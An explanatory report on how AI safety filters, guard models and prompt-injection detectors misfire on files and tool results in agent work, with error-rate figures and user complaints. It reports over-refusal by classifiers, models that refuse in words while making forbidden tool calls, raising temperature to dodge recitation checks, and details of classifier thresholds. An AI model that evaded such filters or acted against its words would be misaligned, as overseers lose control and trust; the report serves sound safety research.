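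Developers in these threads asked Google how to switch the check off or exempt documents they had the right to use. One person in the FDA thread, who may or may not work for Google, recommended making the prompt "as unique as possible" and raising the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random. This might avoid a match, but only by making the extracted text less accurate. The threads on File Search, legal documents, scans and accounting records contain no reply from Google. Users in the older thread pointed to an entry in Google's issue tracker that had been open for two months without a visible update.

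### Which blocks involved copying

LlamaIndex's account of its own outage is the clearest case of a recitation check interfering with agents as they copy text. The company sells LlamaParse, a service in which several agents process a document in turn. Its *Engineering Insights* explains that the agents were extracting text and passing it down the chain when the model providers' filters flagged the extracts as copyright violations. The output came back empty or cut short, and one type of processing job failed. The company names public laws and technical standards as typical triggers. Its remedy, like the advice in the FDA thread, is to retry at a different temperature so that the model paraphrases. Paraphrasing may be acceptable for a news article, but it could change the meaning of a law.

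The table sorts the cases by where the blocked text probably came from. "API" means that a program called the model directly, with no sign of an agent loop.

| Case | Setting | What the model was writing | Why it belongs here |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Copied from the context** | | | |
| LlamaParse | Agents | Extracts for the next agent | The agents had the document |
| FDA documents | API | Extracted text | The PDF was in the request |
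| Scanned documents | API, though the developer calls it an agent | Extracted text | The scan was in the request |
| Public recordings | API | Transcripts | The audio was in the request |
| Job descriptions | API | Parsed fields | The description was in the request |
| **Recalled from training** | | | |
| GPL, September 2025 | Agent | A licence file | The download had failed |
| AGPL, May 2026 | Probably an agent | A licence | The post mentions no supplied text |
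| 13 licences | Chat | The full text of each | The prompt only asked for the text |
| Numbers, cities, PHP code | API | Short standard answers | The prompts had nothing to copy |
| **Unknown** | | | |
| AGPL, January 2026 | Agent | New and modified licences | Edits suggest copying, new files suggest recall |
| LICENSE.txt in Cursor | Agent | Probably a licence file | The agent may or may not have read a copy |
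| File Search | API with a search tool | An answer about the user's files | Google returned no text |
| Legal documents | API | A summary | Standard clauses could come from either source |
| Accounting records | API | Labels | Google returned no text |

In another Cursor case, *Getting request violated model provider acceptance policy*, Anthropic's filter blocked a harmless request to generate a word list. Cursor's staff called the block a false positive from a classifier and suggested a retry. A published word list could trigger a recitation check, but the reference to a policy violation suggests a harm classifier.

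There is the least evidence on the case that matters most for agents, which is copying text they have been given. The Claude cases mostly involve agents, but the text probably came from the model's training data. The Gemini cases include plenty of copying, but mostly in direct API calls. Only LlamaIndex clearly describes an agent copying text, and it doesn't name the provider whose filter caused its outage. A Gemini agent that copies a file would probably trigger the same check as a direct call, because the output has the same form, but none of these reports tests that.

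## How harm classifiers judge a context full of files and tool results

A harm classifier estimates how likely a piece of text is to be harmful, rather than comparing it with an index as a recitation check does. The classifier is usually a language model trained for this task, and the service blocks the text if the estimate is too high. Anthropic has published two detailed papers on this method, both about weapons of mass destruction, and describes the classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5, launched in June 2026, as an extension of that work.

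### From written rules to a score

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) described the original design in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It starts with a "constitution", written rules that sort topics into harmful and harmless. In the rules on chemical weapons, for example, explaining high-school chemistry is harmless and purifying restricted chemicals is harmful. Spelling out what is allowed helps keep the classifier from blocking every question on the subject.

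A classifier learns from labelled examples, so the researchers had a language model without safety training write questions on all the topics, then harmful and harmless answers. They translated and paraphrased this material to make it more varied. They also added harmless text collected from outside contractors rather than from real users' conversations.

With these examples they trained two classifiers. The input classifier reads the whole prompt before the main model answers. The output classifier reads only the answer. After each token, it estimates the probability that the full answer will turn out to be harmful, including the part that the model has yet to write. If sₜ is the estimate after token t and θ is the threshold, the service applies one rule:

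**Stop the answer at the first token t for which sₜ > θ.**

An answer therefore gets through only if its highest score stays within the threshold, so one token mistakenly scored above it is enough to block the whole answer. This makes long outputs more likely to be blocked by mistake. A 300-token chat reply gives the classifier 300 chances to err, while an agent rewriting a 10,000-token file gives it 10,000. The risk grows more slowly than the length, because neighbouring tokens usually get similar scores.

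To set the thresholds, the researchers tried many combinations for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. They measured false positives on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and OR-Bench, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful, neither of which is made up of agent sessions. One limit was that the classifiers could raise the false-positive rate on multi-turn WildChat conversations by at most half a percentage point.

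An early version, tuned to catch as many attacks as possible, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. An improved version targeting chemical weapons raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. That is 19 extra refusals, so with a simple margin of error, the true increase could be between about 0.2 and 0.55 points. The increase was more noticeable for chemistry questions.

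### Scoring an answer together with its context

A classifier that reads only the answer can't identify what the answer refers to. The sentence "Change 16 to 32 on line 40 and it will run" is ordinary debugging if line 40 belongs to a payroll program, but if it belongs to ransomware, the sentence helps get the ransomware working. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers list debugging as a benign use and debugging malware as a prohibited one, so a classifier has to read the file to apply the right rule.

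Cunningham and colleagues built an exchange classifier that reads both sides of a conversation. Its first version was an input classifier that read the conversation as it grew, with no special training for the task. The researchers paid people to attack the system and counted the attacks that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The older pair of classifiers let through 13 such attacks in 695,000 attempts, and the exchange classifier let through two in 226,000.

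At the older rate, we would expect about four successes in 226,000 attempts, so a count of two could easily be luck. But two later systems that also read the whole exchange let through five of 569,000 attempts and one of 198,000. Together, the three systems let through eight attacks, compared with about 19 expected at the older rate. The testing conditions changed somewhat between systems, but reading the context does seem to catch more misuse.

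It also costs more. The first exchange classifier needed about 50% more computation than the older pair, which is why the production system screens traffic with its small probe first. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the final score for those exchanges combines the two:

**final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score**

In a December 2025 trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system flagged 0.05% of queries, or roughly one in 110 of those the probe had forwarded. The system added only 3.5% as much computation as the older pair.

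In the paper's comparison of refusal rates on production traffic, the classifiers that read more text refused fewer queries than the older pair. The older pair refused 0.073% of queries, the first exchange classifier 0.038% and the production system 0.050%. Context can show that an answer is harmless as well as that it is harmful. However, these rates are averages over all traffic, and the rate for a coding agent with 50 files in its context may be far from the average. They also cover only weapons of mass destruction, which most code has nothing to do with.

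The paper also identifies two ways training can produce false alarms. One is the isolated spike, where a single token wrongly gets a high score and the service stops the whole answer. To reduce this problem, the researchers averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens during training and take a running average when the probe is in use.

The other comes from labelling each text as a whole as either harmful or harmless. Suppose two texts open with the same harmless page, and only one goes on to give instructions for a weapon. Ordinary training pulls the estimated probability of harm for the shared page towards 50%, although nothing on that page is dangerous. Cunningham and colleagues changed the probe's training so that passages it already scores as harmless have almost no effect, while confident false alarms are penalised heavily.

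### What the current checks read, and how cautious they are

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* says that the checks on Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 cover everything the model reads, including memory, web search results, files and content from connectors, which link Claude to outside services such as email. The page warns users that "content you didn't type" can cause a block. It does not say whether the checks treat a sentence in a file differently from the same sentence in a user's instruction.

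Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes these safeguards as "intentionally broad". The classifiers block some requests that Anthropic knows are probably benign, and the company calls this zone the "safety margin". It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so a request has to look clearly safe to get through.

A short calculation shows why a company might choose this. Let q be the classifier's estimate of the probability that a request is harmful. Suppose that blocking a harmless request is a loss of 1 unit and allowing a harmful one is a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is then 1,000q from allowing the request and 1 − q from blocking it, so blocking is better whenever q is above 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. These numbers are invented because Anthropic doesn't publish its own, but any company that considers misuse far worse than a lost answer will end up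 with a low threshold.

A low threshold makes the files in an agent's context matter more. Suppose the classifier estimates a 0.05% chance that an ordinary request is harmful, and the request passes. The agent then reads an article about malware, which the classifier treats as weak evidence of bad intent that multiplies the odds by four. The estimate for the next request rises to 0.2%, which is over the threshold, so the service blocks it even though it is still 99.8% likely to be harmless by the classifier's estimate. The article would have made no difference if the threshold had been 50%.

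Anthropic has both loosened and tightened what its classifiers block. In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this method in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it would also flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which make up much of coding agents' work.

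The biology update in August, by contrast, was meant to narrow a block. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, so it rewrote the constitution with detailed exceptions for benign uses, generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. Many of the earlier blocks therefore came from how the company had written its rules, not from random errors in applying them.

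By September, Anthropic reported that its false-positive rates were lowest for biology, frontier language model development, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's outputs). The remaining category on its list, offensive cybersecurity, is the closest to ordinary programming. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 because the model was more capable, but it also changed the safeguards to produce fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch. The safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, a less capable model.

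More capable models will put further pressure on these settings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. In a passage quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), he explains that Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which it had found "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

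The quoted passage doesn't specify whether the classifiers missed too much misuse or blocked too much harmless work. The reference to more capable models suggests they missed too much misuse, since a missed request does more damage when the model is better at carrying it out. In the calculation above, more damage per miss lowers the threshold, so the service will block more harmless work unless the classifiers also become more accurate.

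### Why harmless context can look harmful

An incident report about ransomware lists, in order, the commands the attackers ran and the files they encrypted. A request for help carrying out a ransomware attack could contain many of the same words. A classifier that relies partly on subject matter may confuse the two.

Some evidence suggests that subject matter alone raises scores. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than separate classifiers did. They also describe a two-step system from OpenAI whose first step only determines whether text is related to biology. A harmless biology paper should trigger that step, and the second step has to recognise that the paper is harmless. But neither example compares a document with a request on the same subject, so the idea that this confusion causes blocks in agent tasks remains a hypothesis.

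Anthropic's rules are meant to allow such reading, and they list log analysis, incident response, news about cyberattacks and the reverse engineering of malware as benign uses. Yet Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, warns that the classifiers may interrupt malware analysis on the company's generally available models. These interruptions could come from classifier errors or from the safety margin, which by design includes some work that the rules list as benign.

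The training data may cause another kind of error, because much of it resembles chat. In the 2025 design, the synthetic examples were question-and-answer pairs, and the false-positive tests used chat conversations. Sharma and colleagues note that they tested the system's resistance to attacks only in a chatbot with preset questions, which left open how it would perform in other settings. The 2026 paper likewise defines an exchange as one between a user and an assistant. Its main tests of the probe cut text off at 20,000 tokens, which an agent can exceed by reading a few large files.

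This mismatch could plausibly lead to false positives, though that is a hypothesis. The 2025 paper describes generating long prompts as simulated attacks, but it calls the harmless examples for the input classifier "queries". If most of the long prompts in training were attacks, the classifier could have learned to treat length itself as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to production traffic could improve later classifiers.

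Newer classifiers may already be trained on examples of agents at work. Anthropic designed Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers to stop agents from carrying out several stages of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving through it, and it would be hard to train a classifier to do this without such examples. But if most of the examples show attacks, the classifier could still misjudge an agent that uses the same tools for ordinary system administration.

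Sensitive words may also accumulate over a long session. In a few hours, a coding agent can read a script that "kills" processes, a library that "injects" dependencies and a note about an "exploit" in an old package. A classifier that scores the whole context might flag the combination as a sign of an attack, even though each word has an ordinary meaning.

The explanation that sensitive words add up across files is the least certain. The probe averages its scores over a short run of recent tokens, so a word from an early file can affect the score only through the main model's activations. Long stretches of ordinary code could also dilute the sensitive words. A block late in a session doesn't prove accumulation, because a longer session also gives the agent more chances to open a single file that would have caused a block on its own. A researcher could test this by repeating the blocked request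 with different parts of the history removed. If removing any one of several files lets the request through, and none of them causes a block alone, accumulation is the more likely explanation.

Finally, a classifier often can't tell from the text who wrote it or why the agent is reading it. But that information can be decisive. In its rules, Anthropic lists penetration testing, in which a company pays people to break into its own systems, under "high-risk dual use", and says that legitimate testing differs from the harmful kind in who does it and under what authorization. The same exploit code could come from a hired tester, a criminal or a public database that the agent searched.

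Security professionals can get access to Anthropic's models with less restrictive classifiers if they prove their identity and describe their work through its verification program. This identifies the account holder but not the author of each file, and it doesn't help a web developer whose agent comes across exploit code.

The training labels described by Cunningham and colleagues don't record who wrote the text either, because each exchange has a single label. If the harmful passage in an example came from a web page, the label is the same as if the user had written it. The classifier therefore plausibly learns to attribute the whole exchange to the user. Confirming this would require a test that moves the same passage between the user's message and a tool result and changes nothing else.

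### How small error rates add up over a task

Anthropic's published rates count different things, so they can't simply be ranked:

| Classifiers | Published rate | Counted per |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons version, 2025 | 0.38 percentage points more refusals | Conversation |
| Production version, December 2025 | 0.05% flagged | Query |
| Fable 5 at launch, June 2026 | Safeguards triggered in less than 5% | Session |

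If each harmless request has a probability p of a mistaken block, and the n requests in a task are independent, the chance that they all get through is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one block is:

**1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

| Requests in the task | p = 0.05% | p = 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.38% |
| 20 | 1.0% | 7.3% |
| 200 | 9.5% | 53% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 98% |

An error rate that few chat users would notice can therefore seriously obstruct a long task. But the table shows what would follow from each value of p, not how often blocks happen. The 0.05% includes correct blocks as well as mistaken ones. The 0.38% is a rate per conversation, so the rate per request was probably lower. If a typical conversation had five independent requests, the rate per request would be about 0.08%.

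The formula also treats requests as independent, although an agent's requests share most of their text. If a classifier scores the whole context and a file pushes the score over the threshold, the same file will probably do so again at the next request. A file that has been in the context for 50 requests without causing a block is unlikely to cause one by itself at the next.

If 1,000 tasks make 200 requests each and the service blocks 100 of the 200,000 requests, the rate per request is 0.05%. If the blocks fall at random, they affect about 95 tasks, which matches the 9.5% in the table. If all 100 blocks instead fall in one task, because its agent opens a file halfway through and the service blocks every request after that, the rate per request is still 0.05%, but only 0.1% of tasks have a block.

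If each task makes n requests and the average block rate per request is p, the share of tasks with at least one block lies between p and np. It is lowest when blocks occur only in tasks where every request is blocked, and highest when no task has more than one block. For p = 0.05% and n = 200, the range is 0.05% to 10%, so we can learn little about the risk to a task from the published rate alone.

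Counting the pieces of new text is more realistic than counting requests. If an agent makes 200 requests but reads only 30 new files and pages, and each file or page has a 0.05% chance of causing a block, the risk of a block is about 1.5%. This estimate leaves out the new text that the agent writes with every request, which an exchange classifier also scores.

The shared text also makes retrying less useful. Anthropic tells users who switch back to Fable after a block that the safeguards may trigger again if the original request is still in the conversation, and that editing the message often helps. A file that stays in the context should be able to trigger them again too, but a user can't fix that by rewording a message. A retry is more likely to work if the model's answer caused the block, since the model may word it differently the second time.

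Blocks also cluster by subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on *GPQA Diamond*, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. The safeguards must therefore have blocked more than a third of the questions, although they triggered in less than 5% of sessions overall. The result predates the August update to the biology rules.

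For *Agents' Last Exam*, a benchmark for agents, the same article gives a pass rate of 22.8% on tasks that Fable 5 completed itself, 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to an older model, and 22.0% overall. If the overall rate is a simple weighted average, the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks, since (22.8 − 22.0) / (22.8 − 17.6) ≈ 0.15. That is at least three times the per-session rate at launch. The tasks may have been longer than ordinary sessions, or closer to the subjects that the classifiers guard.

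An average error rate can be misleading when rates differ between subjects, even if requests within each task are independent. Suppose the error rate is 0.01% per request for 99% of tasks and 4% for the other 1%, perhaps those in security or toxicology. The average is about 0.05%. Over 200 requests, an ordinary task would have a 2% chance of at least one block, while a task in the sensitive group would almost certainly have one. About 3% of all tasks would have at least one block, compared with 9.5% if every task had the average rate.

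## Measured error rates of guard models on retrieved and tool-returned text

Researchers can measure a classifier's mistakes most directly on guard models, harm classifiers that developers can download and run themselves. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested Meta's guard model Llama-Guard-3-8B on 60 labeled tool calls. It caught 85% of the calls that broke a safety policy and wrongly blocked 9% of the harmless ones. Ray also tested the model on instructions from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant commands in the emails, bank records and other data that a simulated agent reads. Llama Guard caught only 54% of 35 planted commands and wrongly blocked 10% of 97 ordinary user tasks.

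These samples are small. The 54% represents 19 commands and has a 95% confidence interval of about 38% to 70%. The interval for the 10% false-block rate is about 6% to 18%. Ray also gave the guard model only the sentence stating each task or command, without any tool results. The 10% therefore applies to short instructions, and the rate for an agent reading long files could be higher or lower.

### Harmful text and harmful actions

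Guard models sort text using a taxonomy, a list of forbidden categories such as malware, fraud and violence, but many attacks on agents fit none of them. For example, "Send this file to the following address" is an ordinary request when it comes from the account's owner, but an attempted theft when it appears in a stranger's email. Ray points out that several of the attackers' commands with low risk scores contain no sign of where they came from.

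A taxonomy of subjects also leaves out what an action does. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of "rm -rf /", a command to delete every file on a Unix computer. Yang argues that Llama Guard's verdict on the command depends on the surrounding text, although the command is dangerous because nobody can undo the deletion.

Ray also cites *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), which analysed 17,420 runs in which six leading language models had access to sensitive records through tools. Sometimes a model refused a request in its text while making the forbidden tool call. One queried clinical data and exported a document while writing that it had to follow data protection protocols. This happened 219 times even when the instructions told the models to check that each action was authorised. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, 2026) found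 a similar difference between what models wrote and what they did in simulated financial transactions. Two models followed every rule when they could only write text, but broke rules in up to 85% of cases once they had tools.

Both experiments tested the models' own behaviour, so they support Ray's explanation of guard models only by analogy. *ASEval* (2026) provides more direct evidence from two guard models that checked every turn of an agent's work. Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B caught 3.3% to 17.8% of harmful runs and raised false alarms in 2.7% to 5.2% of harmless conversations. Llama-Guard-3-8B raised few false alarms, but that is little evidence of accuracy because it caught only 2.7% to 5.6% of harmful runs.

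A stricter check can block too much. In another of Ray's experiments, a small general-purpose model rated each tool call and blocked those it rated risky while an agent worked through 949 AgentDojo episodes. Successful attacks fell from 45 to 4, but the check blocked 78% of all calls. In the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without the check, it blocked 85% of calls and cut the agent's success rate from 26.4% to 16.3%.

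The same guard model can also have very different error rates at different stages of an agent's work. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers agents that act in a physical or simulated space, reports that Llama Guard raised false alarms on 18.39% of safe tasks at the planning stage and 2.68% at the perception stage. But the guard model reads different material at each stage, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the stage from that of the text.

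### Adding documents to a fixed question

In retrieval-augmented generation, a program looks up documents and adds them to the user's question before the model answers. She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) used this setting in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* to isolate the effect of text that a model only reads. They tested Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 and two general-purpose OpenAI models, gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B, which they prompted to act as guard models.

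For the input check, each guard model classified 6,795 harmful questions, first alone and then with five Wikipedia passages added. For the output check, the researchers used 54,179 answers from eight language models. They kept each question and answer fixed and added the passages only to the guard model's context. They then repeated the experiment with 1,569 harmless questions, most of them written to sound harmful.

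| | Harmful questions | Harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Input verdicts that changed | 10.9% | About 14% |
| Changes from right to wrong | 72% | 33% |
| Output verdicts that changed | 8.4% | Sometimes more than for harmful questions |
| Changes from right to wrong, in a hand-checked sample | 64% of 150 | 62% of 50 |

In the input check, the passages mostly pushed verdicts towards "safe". The share of harmful questions that the models missed rose by 7.3 percentage points, and the models raised fewer false alarms on harmless ones. The researchers suggest that guard models may associate encyclopaedic text with safe content, or may default to "safe" when the context is more complex.

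This is partly reassuring for an agent's user, since adding retrieved text doesn't automatically make a guard model more likely to flag a request. However, the averages imply that about five in every 100 harmless questions went from a correct "safe" to a false alarm, while about nine went the other way. The questions came from test sets meant to provoke false alarms, so there were more false alarms to correct than there would be with ordinary questions. The passages were also harmless encyclopaedia text, and a folder of exploit code might increase false alarms instead.

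The output results are less encouraging, but the sample for harmless questions had only ten changed verdicts per guard model. Nine of Llama Guard 2's ten were new errors, compared with three of gpt-oss-120B's. Of all 200 hand-checked changes, across harmful and harmless questions, 46.5% went from "safe" to "unsafe".

A single retrieved passage caused most of the changed verdicts, and adding up to ten made little further difference for most models. The researchers also tried telling the guard models to ignore retrieved passages. This reduced the number of changed verdicts for three of the five input checks and all five output checks, but for four of the input checks, a larger share of the remaining changes were errors. The passages were part of the user's message in this experiment, so the guard models had to infer which words were the user's.

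### Specialist terms and quoted language

Guard models may also misclassify professional documents whose terms have specialist meanings. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) give the example of a request for ways to hide "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so the request may be about misleading investors. The team trained a guard model on finance, medicine and law and tested it on 2,275 examples labelled by experts. It outperformed WildGuard, an earlier guard model, by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses.

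These gains are in a single score that combines missed harm and false alarms. The researchers trained the model on harmless prompts about the same technical terms, which should help it avoid blocking a subject outright. But the test covers prompts and responses, not retrieved documents, so it doesn't measure how often a guard model would stop an agent reading contracts or medical papers.

Quotation causes mistakes even in short texts. In *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation*, Zhang, Peng and Loftin (2026) asked four general-purpose models to judge 20,000 public comments by their wording alone and to excuse mild, joking or quoted language unless it was severe or dominant. The models found 83% to 94% of the offensive comments, but their overall accuracy was only 57% to 63%, so most of their errors must have been false alarms.

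The researchers used another model's scores as the correct labels and checked a sample of them against human judgements, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The mistake is still relevant to agents, which often read hostile language in complaints, news articles and moderation logs without endorsing it.

### Injection detectors on harmless tool results

The best measurements on tool results are of prompt-injection detectors, which developers often use to screen those results before an agent reads them. A prompt injection is text meant to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. The detectors are designed to flag instructions rather than dangerous subjects, but a detector that relies on particular words can make the same kind of mistake as a harm classifier.

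NotInject, an early test of this problem, consists of 339 harmless prompts that contain words common in attacks. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that adding one new detector to a set of pattern-matching rules raised false alarms on NotInject from 3 to 13. The rules also had a false-positive rate of 31.8% on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless agent tasks, because they flagged ordinary combinations of verbs and administrative nouns.

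*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports that NotInject's creators acknowledged it may underestimate false alarms on realistic prompts. Shire and Kim built a larger successor with 1,472 harmless prompts about security, instructions and similar subjects, taking 872 from public collections and writing 600 themselves. Llama Guard 3-1B flagged 18.0% of the harmless prompts and caught 42% of the injections in the main test set. Meta's injection detector, Prompt Guard 2, flagged 15.2% and caught 37%, while ProtectAI's detector flagged 21.6% and caught 86%.

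A simple keyword detector flagged 22.9% of the same harmless prompts but caught only 3.5% of injections. Shire and Kim take this as evidence that security vocabulary causes many false alarms. Raising the threshold would not remove them all, because in one training run of the researchers' own best detector, 32.1% of the harmless prompts scored 0.9 or higher on a scale from 0 to 1.

They also altered 333 of the harmless prompts in three ways, one of which wrapped the text in JSON, a data format that many tools return. Across all three alterations, Llama Guard flagged 22.2%, Prompt Guard 2 flagged 33.2% and ProtectAI's detector flagged 45.3%. The combined figures don't show how much the JSON contributed.

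*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) directly measured false alarms on harmless tool results. Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks without a language model, so no attack could be present in the results. The replay produced 339 results from 97 AgentDojo tasks and 1,533 from 675 tasks in τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu counted a task as blocked if a detector flagged any of its results.

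The table shows six of the 15 detectors. The false alarm figures use each detector's default threshold. The last column shows how many planted instructions each detector caught after Liu adjusted its threshold to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless results. In each cell, the first figure is for AgentDojo and the second is for τ-bench.

| Detector | Harmless results flagged | Harmless tasks blocked | Injections caught |
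|---|---|---|---|
| JasperLS | 78.5% / 93.1% | 97.9% / 99.6% | 23.4% / 18.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% / 66.9% | 69.1% / 80.3% | 0.5% / 10.1% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% / 11.0% | 59.8% / 20.9% | 2.1% / 52.7% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 6.5% / 46.2% | 17.5% / 67.7% | 72.2% / 15.2% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% / 0.0% | 2.1% / 0.0% | 69.4% / 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% / 0.7% | 0.0% / 1.6% | 82.2% / 100.0% |

The AgentDojo tasks averaged 3.5 tool results each. If ProtectAI v2's errors had been independent, a 30.1% error rate per result would have blocked about 71% of tasks, close to the 69.1% that Liu found. For PIGuard, the same calculation gives about 71%, but the measured rate was 59.8%, so its errors were more concentrated in certain tasks.

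Many of these false alarms were on text about harmless subjects. PIGuard gave the message "Password updated." the highest possible score, 1.00. ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages and 1.2% of emails, far below its rates on tool results. The format of tool results seems to be part of the reason. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's results and left only the values, PIGuard's false alarms fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, while it caught almost the same share of attacks.

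Training on similar material probably helps too. Horizon-Labs, the best detector on both benchmarks, was trained on tool results with planted instructions. PIGuard was trained on 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. Inside tool results, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the attacks it had been trained on and 55.8% of the new ones.

Even the low rates in the table may understate how often false alarms occur in use. With no false alarms in 339 results, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an agent that reads 20 results would have a 16% chance of at least one false alarm. The subject of the text also matters. Prompt Guard 2 flagged almost none of Liu's calendar entries, orders and other records, but 15.2% of Shire and Kim's harmless prompts, many of which were about security. The error rate for an agent that reads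 vulnerability reports may be closer to 15.2%.

### The same text in three positions

None of these results shows how much a verdict depends on where the text came from. A convincing test would submit each passage in a large set, some harmful and some not, as a user message, as a tool result and as the model's own output. It would keep the passage's wording, formatting and length the same, along with the user's request, the rest of the conversation, the classifier and its threshold.

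Each passage would then serve as its own comparison. Suppose a classifier blocks 60 of 1,000 harmless passages only when they are in a user message, and another 10 only when they are in a tool result. Moving the passages from user messages to tool results would lower the false-alarm rate by five percentage points. Results on the harmful passages would show whether the move also made the classifier miss more of them.

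No published study appears to have run this test in full. Ray comes closest, with 123 pairs of cases from AgentDojo. Both cases in a pair contained the same proposed tool call, the same instruction requesting it and the same unrelated text. In one, the user gave the instruction and a tool returned the unrelated text. In the other, Ray swapped the sources, so the call was no longer authorised.

A language model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised call a higher risk score in 116 of the 123 pairs. One with 3 billion did so in 15 pairs and gave equal scores in the rest, and one with half a billion gave equal scores in every pair. A model that receives provenance can therefore use it, but may not use it. These were general-purpose models that Ray prompted to rate risk, not guard models. The test also did not include the model's output as a source.

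It also tested whether a call was authorised. In that test, an instruction is more suspicious if it comes from a tool than if it comes from the user. For a harm classifier, text from a tool can be less suspicious, because text that the user didn't write is weaker evidence of the user's intent.

Liu tested how Sheltron, an injection detector that accepts a tag for a text's source, performs when only that tag changes. Changing the tag from "other" to tool result cut false alarms from 85.6% to 4.4% on the harmless τ-bench results and from 28.6% to 10.6% on AgentDojo. At a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, however, the change lowered the share of AgentDojo attacks that Sheltron caught from 30.3% to 20.1%, while slightly raising the share it caught on τ-bench.

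More context can raise a detector's false alarm rate. When Liu also gave Sheltron the user's request as a separate input, its false alarm rate on τ-bench rose from 4.4% to 69.7%. Sheltron can accept this input, but its documentation doesn't describe this use. One possible reason for the increase is that Sheltron had not been trained on inputs of this kind.

### Limits for providers' private classifiers

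The percentages above don't show how often Anthropic's or Google's filters make errors. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, target a narrower range of content than most open guard models and use different inputs and thresholds.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open guard model built on Anthropic's published method of generating training data from written rules. Its developers paired each harmful subject with harmless prompts that use similar words. Across seven benchmarks, the smaller version wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless prompts and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The model checks only user prompts, so these rates don't show how a classifier treats tool results or judges an answer together with its context.

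Error rates on chat or ordinary prose may be a poor guide to error rates on tool results. In Liu's tests, the detectors with the most false alarms on one agent benchmark also tended to have the most on the other, but results on ordinary text did not predict which detectors these would be. A provider's private classifier could therefore have a low refusal rate in chat but a higher one for agents, though this is an inference because Liu did not test commercial detectors.

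Ray's experiment gives a hint of how private filters behave. Some of the models that rated risk ran on commercial services, and Ray counted any block by a service's content filter as a "violation" verdict. Ray writes that this lowered two models' accuracy scores, which would happen if the filters had blocked some harmless instructions that the models were only supposed to rate.

Outside researchers could already run two parts of the three-position test on a private classifier by sending the same passages through the provider's API as user messages and as tool results, then recording which ones the service blocks. The output part is harder because the main model would have to write out each passage exactly, and it might refuse or change the wording. Only the provider can send a fixed text directly to its output filter.

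## Reported harm-filter blocks during coding, search and document work

In mid-2025, Claude Code users filed two or three reports a month on GitHub about usage-policy blocks on work that seemed harmless. In April 2026 they filed more than 30. *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (yurukusa, 2026) credits both figures to The Register, a technology news site. Complaints like these make up most of the public evidence on how providers' private harm classifiers treat text an agent has read.

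### The rise in complaints

The Register published its count on 23 April, the week after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic had promoted the model for hard coding work that previously needed close supervision. AIFlow's (2026) summary of the article said an updated classifier was rejecting legitimate requests from paying customers. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* reports that users said the classifier had flagged content including ordinary conversations about software, computational biology, material for a cybersecurity lab and prompts in Russian.

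Opus 4.7 can't account for the whole rise. On 6 April, before Opus 4.7 was released, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Tim Becker and other security researchers were getting errors about "violative cyber content" when they resumed work that Claude Code had accepted days earlier. Becker was developing exploits, which Anthropic restricts on purpose, so these blocks may have been correct under its rules. A count of complaints doesn't separate such cases from false positives.

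The count also isn't adjusted for the number of users. If ten times as many people were using Claude Code in April 2026 as in mid-2025, 30 complaints a month would be the same rate as three. Press coverage can raise the count too, because people are more likely to report a block once they know others have had one.

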